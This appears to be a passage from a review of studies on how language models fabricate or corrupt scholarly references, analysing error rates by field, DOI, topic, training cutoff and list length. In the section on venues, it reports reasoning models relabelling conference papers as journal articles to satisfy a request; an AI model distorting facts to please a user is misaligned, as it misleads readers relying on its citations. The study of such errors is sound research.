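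Niimi's data would give a similar result if the first author and co-authors counted as one field, because that field would be wrong whenever the co-authors were, and they are nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than 1,000 citations. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues also supports ranking authors low for accuracy, because their models made many mistakes with names even when the prompt supplied the real title. Chen and colleagues' models usually got the venue right less often than the title, and Niimi similarly finds that GPT-4.1 learned venues later than titles.

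Chen and colleagues' scores are so low because they include fabricated references, but this alone does not explain the order of the fields. If 60% of a model's references were fabricated and counted as wrong in every field, every score would fall by the same 60%. The order changes only if chance matches raise some fields' scores more than others. An invented reference can easily have the same year as another paper, but will almost never have the same full list of authors.

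Chen and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models do much better. Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, without search, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 published papers. A reference passed their test if the title matched closely, the author list matched roughly and the first author's surname was correct. The pass rate was 78.3% at the lower of two reasoning-effort settings and 84.8% at the higher.

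The share fell to 61.5% and 71.7% when the year also had to be exact and the identifiers could not conflict. So at each setting, at least 13% of GPT-5.5's references passed on title and authors but had a problem with the year or identifier. Some of these may have cited a preprint when the database listed the published version. Both shares are far above the 8.0% of Qwen2.5-32B's references with every field right, partly because Mobini and colleagues accepted a half-correct author list.

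### How a model can get the year wrong

GPT-4.1 sometimes gave an exact title with the wrong year. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when research on the topic was most active and gives a year from that period, rather than recalling the year as part of the paper's record. Token prediction could work this way, because the words in a title are a good clue to when it was written, even if the model has retained nothing else about the paper.

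The published examples do not establish this. Niimi prints four corrupted references in detail, and GPT-4.1 dated all of them 2023. The correct years are 2020 for two of the papers, 2021 for one and 2022 for the other. But the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023, so the model may have followed the prompt.

One of the four dates is arguably right. Niimi's record for "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" gives 2021, when the article appeared online, but also volume 35 of its journal, which came out in 2023. Many computer science papers have similarly ambiguous dates because a preprint, an online version and a printed issue can appear in different years, so a strict test of the year will count some defensible answers as errors.

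*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, provides a better example. The prompt again showed 2023 as the sample year. One model dated "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" to 2021 and placed it in volume 22 of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but the article appeared in volume 24, in 2023. Copying the sample year would have given the right answer, so 2021 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from when people were discussing the preprint. Volume 22 matches 2021, as in the invented references that Niimi traced, so one wrong guess probably caused both errors.

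### Venues that change with the request

A model may give the wrong venue even when it has learned the right one. In the same study, Niimi asked for articles in peer-reviewed journals on topics where most important papers appear at conferences, and required the models to fill in every field. One answer gave the correct title, authors and year for the Autoformer paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, but listed it in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. The answer also included a volume and an issue, and gave the pages as 1–15 instead of 22419–22430.

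With step-by-step reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 presented a conference paper or preprint as a journal article in 10.8% of its references and Gemini 3 Flash in 12.8%. With reasoning off or at its minimum, the figures were 4.8% and 6.8%, and the models mostly listed conference papers as such despite the restriction to journal articles. Niimi concludes that, to satisfy the request, reasoning models distort facts they could otherwise report correctly. This is plausible for famous papers like Autoformer, but Niimi did not ask the same models for the same papers without the restriction, so it isn't certain that they would have given the right venues.

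The GPT-4.1 experiment may have had a milder version of this problem, because its prompt had a field for the "journal" but none for a conference. This might have led GPT-4.1 to list the paper on retrieval-augmented generation under a journal instead of NeurIPS. But it also listed the Switch Transformers paper under NeurIPS instead of a journal, so the missing field can't explain every error.

### Errors in references to real works

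Three medical studies measured error rates in references that nearly all point to real works. Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, tested GPT-3.5 on kidney disease and found that 378 of its 610 references existed. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked 141 real references that GPT-4o gave in short reviews of mental disorders. Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, collected 150 references on root-canal dentistry from each of two newer chatbots and found only one fabricated reference in each set. The table gives the percentage of references with an error in each field.

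| Field | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.3 | 15.6 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| Authors | 3 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Year | 10 | 23.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Journal | 14 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 4.0 |
| Volume | – | 30.0 | – | – |
| Pages | – | 29.8 | – | – |
| DOI | 54 | 37.8 | 62.7 | 9.3 |

The DOI was the most error-prone field in the table for three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made slightly more author errors than DOI errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws the same conclusion about DOIs from earlier studies of real references, and adds that titles were the most accurate. Adıgüzel and Çeler used the chatbots' public websites, where the models may have searched the web, so their results may not describe parametric memory.

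Author names are correct much more often in these studies than in Chen and colleagues' table, partly because of the rules for deciding which references are real. Linardon and colleagues, like Walters and Wilder, required both title and authors to match, so a real title with invented authors would count as a fabricated reference, not an author error. Adıgüzel and Çeler did not penalise a list that ended in "et al." if the names before it were right. The 0.3% error rate for titles in the GPT-3.5 study represents one reference in 378. The rate is probably this low because it is hard to find a real paper from a badly wrong title, and a reference that nobody can trace counts as fabricated.

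GPT-4o's errors fit the prediction that models get predictable fields right more often than arbitrary ones. It got the page numbers wrong about twice as often as the journal. Volumes were as unreliable as pages, although a model could in principle work out the volume from a correct year. The other prediction, that models get the start of a DOI right more often than the end, remains untested because these studies mark the whole DOI as right or wrong.

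### Two ways for a DOI to fail

In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 35 references, 33 of which had a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs did not work, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

The difference probably depends on how publishers number their articles. Many invented DOIs will match a real publication if the publisher numbers its articles consecutively, but most will fail if the numbers have large gaps or include extra characters. GPT-4o could also have attached a DOI it had memorized from another paper, but that would more likely lead to an article on a related subject.

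A check that only tests whether a DOI works would have passed 21 of those 33 codes. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) reports such a test on 3,451 references that four models gave on how people in ten countries look for and use information. The researchers counted a DOI as valid if Crossref returned a complete record for it, without comparing the record's title with the reference. More than 80% of the DOIs for India and Bangladesh failed even this test. The share that led to the right paper must have been lower than the share that passed.

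The same study gave each reference one point for each of five parts it contained: authors, title, year, journal and DOI. The average score was at least 4.85 in every country, and India and Bangladesh scored close to the maximum despite having the most invalid DOIs. So the presence of all five parts is no evidence that the details are correct. A working DOI is good evidence for a reference only if it leads to a paper with the same title and authors.

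## Experiments on academic field and narrow topics

The DOI results for India and Bangladesh suggest that errors depend partly on a reference's topic. Fabrication rates also differed widely between early studies of different academic fields, but each study covered only one field. Walters and Wilder tabulated six of them. In the geography study, ChatGPT fabricated 17 of only 18 references (94%). In the other five, all medical, the rate ranged from 17% to 69%. Because the rate varied so much within medicine, the prompts, model version and checking method may matter more than the field. A fair comparison needs one study that tests several fields in the same way.

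### Sciences and humanities

Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this kind, *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*. In the summer of 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 to write introductions to papers on ten topics, with a DOI for every reference. Five topics came from the "natural sciences" (medicine and biomedicine) and five from the "humanities" (philosophy and psychology).

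| Share of references (%) | Natural sciences (55 references) | Humanities (47 references) |
|---|---|---|
| The work exists | 72.7 | 76.6 |
| The DOI exists | 70.9 | 38.3 |
| The DOI leads to the right work | 32.7 | 8.5 |

GPT-3.5 invented works about equally often in both groups, but its DOIs were much less accurate in the humanities. Mugaanyi and colleagues point out that humanities publishers adopted DOIs later and that humanities scholars cite more books, many of which have no DOI. If a user asks for the DOI of such a book, any DOI the model gives will be wrong.

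The sample is too small to show that the two groups have the same fabrication rate. With 102 references, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 20 percentage points in one direction or 13 in the other. The researchers also left out highly specialised topics, so the result is no evidence about narrow ones.

Later papers describe this study inconsistently. Linardon and colleagues correctly report its fabrication rates as 27.3% and 23.4%, but Naser credits it with 3,451 references and a comparison of countries, which belong to the separate study of DOIs in ten countries. The original study's abstract says that the DOIs in the humanities were further from the correct ones, but its table gives a larger average edit distance for the natural sciences, 64 against 42. An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer DOI, and most DOIs have far fewer than 64 characters, so the figures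 are probably similarity scores out of 100, which the researchers' software normally produces. If so, a higher number means a closer match, and the abstract is right.

### Four fields in one audit

Naser's much larger audit found clear differences between fields. At the cut-off of 80, the ten models' hallucination rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

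Like Naser's overall rates, the rates by field include corrupted references and probably some papers picked from supplied lists. The fields probably differ less in outright fabrication than the published figures suggest. If probable matches made up the same share of unmatched references in every field as overall, counting them as real would lower the rates to about 11% in language processing and AI and 21% in structural engineering.

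Naser attributes the difference to training text, which covers AI research more densely than structural engineering, where most journals require a subscription. This fits the results on citation counts, but the size of a field's literature by itself predicts the models' performance poorly. Biomedicine produces far more papers than language processing and AI, yet the models did worse there. A large literature helps only if the training text repeats the particular papers a model tries to cite.

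The topics also differed in how much well-known work they had. The AI list included "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and "prompt engineering for instruction following". The engineering list included "post-tensioned timber connections" and "robustness assessment of truss structures". Naser asked for at least eight influential papers on each topic, which was probably easier for the AI topics. Some of the gap between the fields may therefore be due to the AI topics being more popular and the engineering topics narrower.

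Database coverage could also widen the gap. Naser included Semantic Scholar as one of three databases partly to improve coverage of computer science and biomedicine, so the software may have missed more real papers in engineering. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Given the rough figures of 11% and 21%, nearly half of the engineering references without an acceptable match would have to be real to close it, but only about one in nine of the unmatched references in the validation sample for all fields was real.

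### Forty areas of computer science

GhostCite found a wider range, although all 40 areas it covered belong to computer science. Averaged over 13 models, the share of invalid references ran from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries. Open access is a weak explanation for this range, because free preprints are common throughout computer science. Poor database coverage is also an unlikely explanation, because when Xu and colleagues checked 400 invalid references by hand, only three were real works that the databases had indexed badly.

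The size of the literature doesn't predict the order either. Artificial intelligence had a rate of 57.3%, while computational complexity, a much smaller area, had 32.2%. Grok 4's complete failure in artificial intelligence accounts for only part of this gap, since the other models still average about 54%.

The prompts may be a better explanation. Xu and colleagues asked models for references in a given area "related to" a named representative paper. They don't discuss how this choice affected the averages, but their list of the real titles that models produced most often offers a clue.

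| Area | Invalid references (%) | Most frequent real title |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and language | 28.8 | Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks |
| Computational complexity | 32.2 | Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach |
| Graphics | 32.5 | NeRF: Representing Scenes as Neural Radiance Fields for View Synthesis |
| Human-computer interaction | 59.5 | AttenTrack: Mobile User Attention Awareness Based on Context and External Distractions |
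| Emerging technologies | 69.4 | FCT O-RAN (a paper on building a private 5G test network) |
| Networking | 73.4 | Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm |

The first and third are famous papers, and the second is a standard textbook. The last three are specialised studies that a model would be unlikely to choose from everything written about networking or human-computer interaction, yet the models gave the satellite title 138 times. Xu and colleagues take frequent titles as a sign that a model has stored a paper well, but the models more likely copied the last three titles from the prompt.

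If so, the models had a harder task in some areas than in others. It is harder to find thirty papers related to a study of satellite routing than thirty related to NeRF, a well-known method for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. In eight of the 40 areas, the most frequent title looks like a specialised study, and their average rate is 61%, compared with 50% overall. The averages may therefore reflect the example papers as much as the areas. For example, the most frequent title in "general literature" was a paper on diffusion models, which generate images, so the area's low rate of 31.5% probably describes that topic.

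The hardest areas also differed between models. In hardware architecture, 99.2% of Grok 4's references were invalid but only 8.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of invalid references was 21.8% overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. This increase seems too large to come from a small literature alone, and it may be a reaction to the prompt, like Grok's in artificial intelligence.

### Three mental disorders

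Comparing topics within one field removes some of these problems, because publishing habits and databases are largely the same. Linardon and colleagues did this in June 2025 with three mental disorders. Major depression is the most widely known and heavily researched of the three, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

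They asked GPT-4o to write two literature reviews on each disorder, each in a new session. One was a general overview of the disorder, its effects and its treatment, and the other was a specialised review of digital treatments, such as online therapy programmes. They asked for about 2,000 words per review and at least 20 references, preferably from the previous ten years. The researchers checked all 176 references by hand, much as Walters and Wilder had done.

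| Disorder and review | References | Fabricated | Real | Real with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 34 | 26 |
| Major depression, digital | 33 | 3 (9%) | 30 | 15 |
| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 30 | 18 |
| Binge eating, digital | 24 | 11 (46%) | 13 | 8 |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 21 | 3 |
| Body dysmorphic, digital | 17 | 4 (24%) | 13 | 7 |

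Across the general and specialised reviews combined, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The difference between depression and the other two was statistically significant. GPT-4o fabricated 24% of references in the specialised reviews and 17% in the general ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = .21). Specialisation clearly raised the rate only for binge eating disorder, from 17% to 46%. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate.

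The main weakness is that each combination has only one review. The statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent, but references in the same review share a prompt and the text before them, so one unlucky response can affect many at once. It is safer to treat the study as six results. The two depression reviews had the two lowest fabrication rates, which would happen by chance about once in fifteen experiments if the disorder made no difference. The jump for binge eating disorder is weaker evidence because it compares only two responses.

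The abstract also gives the wrong number of error-free references for body dysmorphic disorder. It reports that 20 of the 34 real references (59%) had no errors, but the table and the main text give 10 of 34 (29%). The mistake hides one of the larger differences between the disorders, since GPT-4o got the details of real papers right about half as often for body dysmorphic disorder as for depression (64%) or binge eating disorder (60%).

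Linardon and colleagues note that more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave 30 real references in its review on depression and 13 in each of the other two. The fabrication rates of those two differ only because GPT-4o wrote 24 references for binge eating disorder and 17 for body dysmorphic disorder, short of the 20 requested. The higher rate for binge eating disorder therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned less about that subject.

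### Large differences between neighbouring topics

Other tests within a single field found even larger differences. Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, asked three chatbots for ten articles on each of 15 finance topics. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the title, authors, journal or year was wrong. GPT-4o made no such errors on financial incentives, but eight of its ten references on cybersecurity in financial services were faulty. At most three of those eight had all four details wrong, so the score includes many corrupted references. Google's Gemini Advanced also made no errors on financial incentives, but all its references on seven other topics were faulty. Cybersecurity is both a newer and a narrower subject, so these results can't separate the effects of newness and narrowness.

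In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and related conditions. They switched off web search, asked for exactly ten references on each topic from 2020 or later, and told the models not to fabricate any. Together, the models fabricated 2 of 30 references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage and 15 of 30 on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once.

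Seifi and Seyfi suggest two reasons. Large, well-known trials dominate research on blood pressure after a haemorrhage, while brain monitoring has had none. Researchers also use different names for the same monitoring techniques. A model may not connect these names, and would then have less text to learn from for each one.

They proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and the topics with many fabrications differed between models. On the topic of persistently raised pressure in the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten references and Grok-4 fabricated none. On the next three topics in the list, Grok-4 fabricated 26 of 30. Each model answered only once per topic, so some of the differences between topics may be due to variation between individual responses.

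*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that large trials are easier to recall. It tested how many relevant medical studies chatbots could find. When it controlled for publication year, citation rate and open access together, the number of participants was the only significant predictor of whether a chatbot found a study. Large trials may appear in guidelines, news reports and teaching material in ways their citation rates don't fully reflect. The result is also evidence against open access having a strong effect, although it concerns which real studies chatbots find, not how often they invent one.

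### Obscure subjects and specific requests

Researchers often call a topic narrow without saying whether little has been written about it or whether the user has described it in detail. These can have opposite effects on fabrication. "Body dysmorphic disorder" is a general request about a little-studied subject. "Digital treatments for major depression" is more specific, but the subject has been studied in over 100 trials. GPT-4o fabricated 32% of its references for the first and 9% for the second. This compares only two responses, but it suggests that a shortage of literature is a bigger problem than a specific request.

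In an older economics experiment, *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s subject classification, at three levels of detail. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references and more than 20% of GPT-4's did not exist. Both models did worse as the prompts became more specific. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, by Buchanan, reports that only 57% of GPT-4's references were real at the narrowest level, and attributes this to a lack of training data on niche topics. That is plausible, but a more detailed economics prompt usually also concerns a less studied subject, so the experiment can't show whether the

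 added detail or the less studied subject caused the decline.

A 2023 healthcare study by Chen and Chen likewise found fewer errors on broad topics than on narrow ones. The two results agree, although Erdem and colleagues describe them as contradictory.

Specificity itself could help by supplying words the model would otherwise have to guess. In the example of the four made-up ecology papers from the chapter on theory, a user who asks about carbon storage leaves the model to choose the author, the place and the type of study, and it may combine them wrongly. If the user asks for a field survey of carbon storage in restored wetlands, the request already contains the whole title, and only one paper fits. The model then only has to add Moreno's name and the journal.

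Linardon and colleagues report a small test in which McGowan and co-workers asked Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, about the evidence on hallucinations in schizophrenia. None of its ten references was accurate. When they asked about research that uses language processing to assess suicidal behaviour, Bard gave five references, all with the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. GPT-4o's reviews of body dysmorphic disorder show a similar pattern. In the specialised review, 7 of the 13 real references had no errors, compared with 3 of 21 in the general one.

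The extra detail helps only if a suitable paper exists and the model has retained it. Otherwise, the model can use the same words to make up a convincing title. Even an exact title may not be enough for an obscure paper. When Zhong and colleagues gave models the real titles of papers with very few citations, the models still got almost all the author names wrong.

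## Experiments on recent literature and training cutoffs

A new paper can be as hard for a model to cite as an obscure one, even if it later becomes famous. A model can't have learned about a paper published after its training cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. If the paper came out shortly before the cutoff, few texts may have mentioned it by then. A model may also invent a work and give it a recent year, which can raise the error rate among references with recent dates even though no real recent paper is involved.

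### Papers published just before the cutoff

The timeline below follows a made-up paper and a model whose training data ends in September 2024.

| Date | Event | Texts that mention the paper so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The authors post a preprint | 2 |
| July 2024 | A conference publishes the paper and indexes list it | 6 |
| September 2024 | The model's training data ends | 7 |
| Early 2025 | The first papers that cite it come out | 25 |
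| October 2026 | A researcher tests the model | 400 |

Other authors need time to read the paper, write their own and get them through review. By 2026 the researcher sees a well-known paper published six months before the cutoff, but the model had at most seven texts to learn it from. It had fewer if the developer didn't collect them all or removed some as duplicates. Real papers show the same lag, including most of the 2024 papers that Shen and colleagues tested.

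A developer's published cutoff can also be misleading. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source, such as Wikipedia, often ends at a very different date. It attributes the mismatch to deduplication problems and to web crawls that contain a lot of older text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' dates with the models' own answers and with test results. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, while the model's own answer was April 2024. Its test performance changed at two dates, February 2023 and December 2024. A model's knowledge may therefore become sparser long before its training data ends.

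### Requests for recent and for seminal papers

In Naser's audit, 74.1% of references were unmatched when models were asked for "recent and influential" papers, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse with recent papers, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). Naser suggests that recent papers may postdate the models' training cutoffs or appear in too few training documents.

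Papers from after the cutoff can't explain the whole gap. The prompt defined "recent" as 2020–2025, which includes several years of literature that the models could have learned. For example, Kim and colleagues estimate that Llama 4 Maverick's training data ended by August 2024, so the model could have answered entirely with papers from 2020 to 2023. The other prompt specified "the most important and influential papers" with no date limits, so the models could name the most famous works of any age. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a paper's age from the effect of its fame.

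Comparing the gap across topics could test this, but Naser reports the gap only by model. Nearly all the literature on "tool use and function calling in language models" is recent, so both prompts cover much the same papers. If the papers' age is the main problem, the gap should be smaller for that topic than for an older one such as the fatigue of welded steel.

Naser does not explain why both rates are well above the audit's overall rate of 41.7%. The number of responses supports the likeliest reason, which is that the total includes papers picked from supplied lists. With 101 topics, two requests, three repetitions and ten models, 6,060 responses came from memory. Another 3,030 came from the condition without citations, which leaves 6,060 of the 15,150 responses for the supplied lists. The prompts asked for at least eight papers from memory and five from a list. If the models gave exactly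 those numbers, about 62% of the references came from memory. If the two requests also produced equal numbers of references and every listed paper matched, the overall rate would be

0.62 × (74.1 + 55.0) / 2 = 40%

This is close to the reported figure, but it doesn't fit the chi-squared value of 917.6 that Naser reports for the difference between the two requests. Chi-squared grows with the sample size, and for a gap this large, this value implies only about 23,000 references from memory, roughly half as many as the calculation requires.

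If the explanation is right, GPT-5-mini's overall rate of 11.4% is a poor measure of how well it recalls papers, because five papers from each of its 606 list responses would make up 3,030 of its 3,555 references.

### Error rates by stated year

Xu and colleagues grouped the references from their 13 models by the publication year the model gave. The share of invalid references rose steadily from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. An exponential curve fits the number of invalid references per year with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit.

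The number of valid references was fairly even from 2000 to 2014, rose until 2020 and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to training cutoffs, but it began too early for that. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have cutoffs of September 2024 and January 2025, according to Kim and colleagues. Citation lag is a better explanation, because papers from 2021 to 2023 had less time to collect mentions.

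The rising share of invalid references is harder to interpret, because when a model invents a reference, it also invents the year. Suppose the model writes 200 references and dates all of them either 2010 or 2024.

| Stated year | Real | Invented | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 2024 | 50 | 90 | 64% |

Readers can't tell from the finished references whether the model recalls recent papers less reliably. If it does, it might have tried to cite 60 papers from 2010 and failed on 10, then tried 140 from 2024 and failed on 90. But a model that recalls papers from both years equally well could produce the same table if it tried 100 from each year, failed on half of each, and dated 90 of its 100 invented references 2024 and the rest 2010.

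The same uncertainty applies to the 98.75% figure for 2025. A model whose training ended in 2024 learned from almost no 2025 papers, so nearly any reference it dates 2025 without search will be wrong. The figure doesn't show why the model chose that year. It may have guessed the year from the topic, as Niimi suggests GPT-4.1 does.

Algaba and colleagues provide some evidence that the way a model dates its references matters. When GPT-4o was asked about 10,000 papers, the references it gave were less likely to exist if they had recent dates, and the nonexistent ones generally had later dates than the references in the papers' own lists. None of the papers was newer than 2021, so the training cutoff is very unlikely to have played a part.

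Between 40% and 50% of GPT-4o's references existed, whatever the year of the paper in the prompt, from 1999 to 2021. Authors most often cite work from the previous five years, so a paper from 2021 calls for much newer references than one from 1999. If GPT-4o were much worse at recalling newer work, it should have done worse on the later papers. The steady rate suggests that much of the decline by stated publication year comes from the dates GPT-4o gave to the references it invented. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o could answer a request about a 2021 paper with older, famous works. Its real references did include fewer works from the most recent years than the human-written lists did.

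Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's references existed more often for papers in the humanities and social sciences than in the exact sciences, and they partly attribute this to the older works those fields cite. That explanation assumes that GPT-4o recalls older works more easily. If GPT-4o only tended to give invented references recent dates, the age of a field's literature would not affect how often the references exist.

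Naser found a smaller difference in dates. Matched references were 11.71 years old on average, counting back from 2025, and unmatched ones were 10.47. Age was the best single predictor of a match, but a weak one. A randomly chosen matched reference would be older than a randomly chosen unmatched one about 62% of the time.

Models don't favour recent work in every task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the papers cited by six models with those cited by human authors. For citations that contrast a study with earlier work, all six models cited older papers than the human authors did, by an average of 2.8 years for GPT-5.1 and 3.1 years for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

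### A test with named papers

To separate these causes, researchers would have to choose the papers themselves, so that the dates a model tends to generate could not affect the result. They could take real papers from each month, from two years before the model's cutoff to one year after it, and match them by field and later citation count. They would then give the model each title and ask for the other details, with search turned off. Accuracy should drop sharply in the month when the training data ends if the cutoff is the problem, but decline gradually over the months before if citation lag is the problem.

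Testing a second model with a later cutoff on the same papers would show whether the drop moves with the cutoff. The researchers could separately measure which years the model tends to assign by asking it for papers on a topic without mentioning dates and recording the years on the references it invents.

Several recent studies use parts of this design, but none tests references month by month. *ScienceMeter* (2025), a study of how models take in new scientific knowledge, sorted 5,148 papers from ten fields into periods before and after each model's cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a cutoff of December 2023, the earlier period ended in September 2023 and the later one began in March 2024. The gap allows for papers that appear online before their official publication date, but it also leaves out the papers that citation lag should affect most.

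The type of question also affects whether accuracy declines after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline on multi-step questions that a language model had written from preprints, but it did find one on fill-in-the-blank questions taken word for word from abstracts. Writing a reference is more like filling in a blank, because the details have to match a particular record.

### Recent papers without search

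Kim and colleagues come closest to the full design, although they grouped papers by year instead of by month. They asked GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether references were genuine without looking anything up. The table shows the percentage of real papers that each model wrongly flagged as hallucinated. The first row covers their main test set, which also includes a few preprints from February 2026. The other two rows cover a later supplement.

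| Publication year | GPT-5.1 (cutoff September 2024) | GPT-5.4 (cutoff August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| 2024 | 56.2 | 28.0 |
| 2025 | 99.3 | 56.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the later cutoff made GPT-5.4 more familiar with the newer papers. But GPT-5.4 also did better on the older papers, which both models could have learned, and it flagged roughly half as many papers as GPT-5.1 in every period, so some of the improvement must have another cause. Topaz and colleagues likewise warn that the newer models in their own comparison may do better partly because their training data extends later. The strongest evidence for an effect of the cutoff is that GPT-5.1 rejected almost every paper from 2025, while GPT-5.4 accepted more than 40% of them.

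A late cutoff did not guarantee good results. Qwen3-235B, with a cutoff of June 2025, flagged 80.9% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025, up from 53.3% in the main set. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 7% in both sets. However, it accepted 84% of the recent papers whose authors it could not name, so its low rate does not show that it remembered the recent papers. Judging references measures a model's tendency to accept them as well as its memory.

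A second test by Kim and colleagues measured memory more directly. They gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for each paper's authors and venue. A paper counted as recalled if at least half of all the distinct surnames in the model's list and the true list appeared in both. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 29%. This order matches the models' training cutoffs, which Kim and colleagues put at no later than August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and October 2025 for Opus 4.7. With only three models, differences in general ability could also explain the order.

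GPT-5.1's complete failure is probably partly due to citation lag. Kim and colleagues treat all the 2024 papers as later than GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024, but four of the six conferences they drew on (AAAI, ICLR, CVPR and ICML) were over by the end of July. The sample therefore almost certainly included papers that were public before the cutoff, and GPT-5.1 recalled none of them. Opus 4.7 also failed on 71% of the papers, although most of them probably came out before its cutoff. Recalling author lists is hard, so the models may have retained more about these papers than their scores indicate.

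Models also often fail to identify which papers are too new to be in their training data. Kim and colleagues added a reminder that training data has a cutoff and told the models to answer "uncertain" if they could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 gave that answer for 94.4% of the references in the 2024–2025 set, but also for 52.7% of those in an older sample, which it was far more likely to have seen in training. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" for nearly everything in both sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of the recent references and 8.7% of the older ones.

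Even so, a model doesn't have to invent details when asked about a paper it has never seen. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well models generate research ideas, asked 21 models to recite the background sections and reference lists of named papers published after nearly all the models' training cutoffs. On average, 91% of the models answered that they did not know a paper's background, and 79% that they did not know its references. Unlike these requests, the prompts used by Xu and colleagues did not allow such an answer, so a model that could not recall suitable recent papers had to cite older ones or invent some. Web search lets models look up papers that were not in their training data, though *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* found that they still get many of the details wrong.

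## Experiments on the number of references requested and the wording of the request

A user who asks for a fixed number of references may request more papers than the model has retained, especially when the topic is narrow or the literature is new. Researchers have tested this by varying the number they request. They have also varied other parts of the request, such as whether it mentions sources and whether it allows the model to decline.

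### Why a quota could cause inventions

A model listing papers on a topic tends to start with the ones it has stored best, because their titles are the most probable continuations. It seldom repeats an entry, so the remaining papers become less familiar as the list grows. The model can stop after six papers if the prompt sets no number, but if the prompt asks for fifteen, stopping at six becomes unlikely and the model is more likely to write another entry in the same format.

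Suppose a model can recall six papers on a topic, names them first and invents the rest.

| References requested | Real | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| 30 | 6 | 24 | 80% |

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls this process facts exhaustion and proposes it as one of three reasons longer answers might contain more errors. The second is error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others later in the answer. The third is that the model has to take account of more preceding text as the answer gets longer.

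These explanations make different predictions for references. If exhaustion is the cause, the first five entries in a list of fifteen should be as accurate as those in a list of five. If errors propagate, an invented reference near the top should make later entries less accurate, even on a topic the model knows well.

### Five, ten or fifteen references

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen and colleagues asked each of nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time. Title accuracy fell with each increase in list length in all nine models, averaging 44.7% for lists of five, 35.6% for ten and 30.1% for fifteen. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest declines, and the average number of correct titles per list.

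| References requested | Qwen2.5-32B: titles correct (%) | Correct titles per list | Qwen3-30B, pretrained only: titles correct (%) | Correct titles per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.8 | 2.3 | 57.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 40.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 4.9 |

Longer lists contained more correct titles but also more wrong ones. When the request rose from ten references to fifteen, Qwen2.5-32B supplied 1.7 more correct titles and 3.3 more wrong ones, while Qwen3-30B supplied only 0.7 more correct titles and 4.3 more wrong ones.

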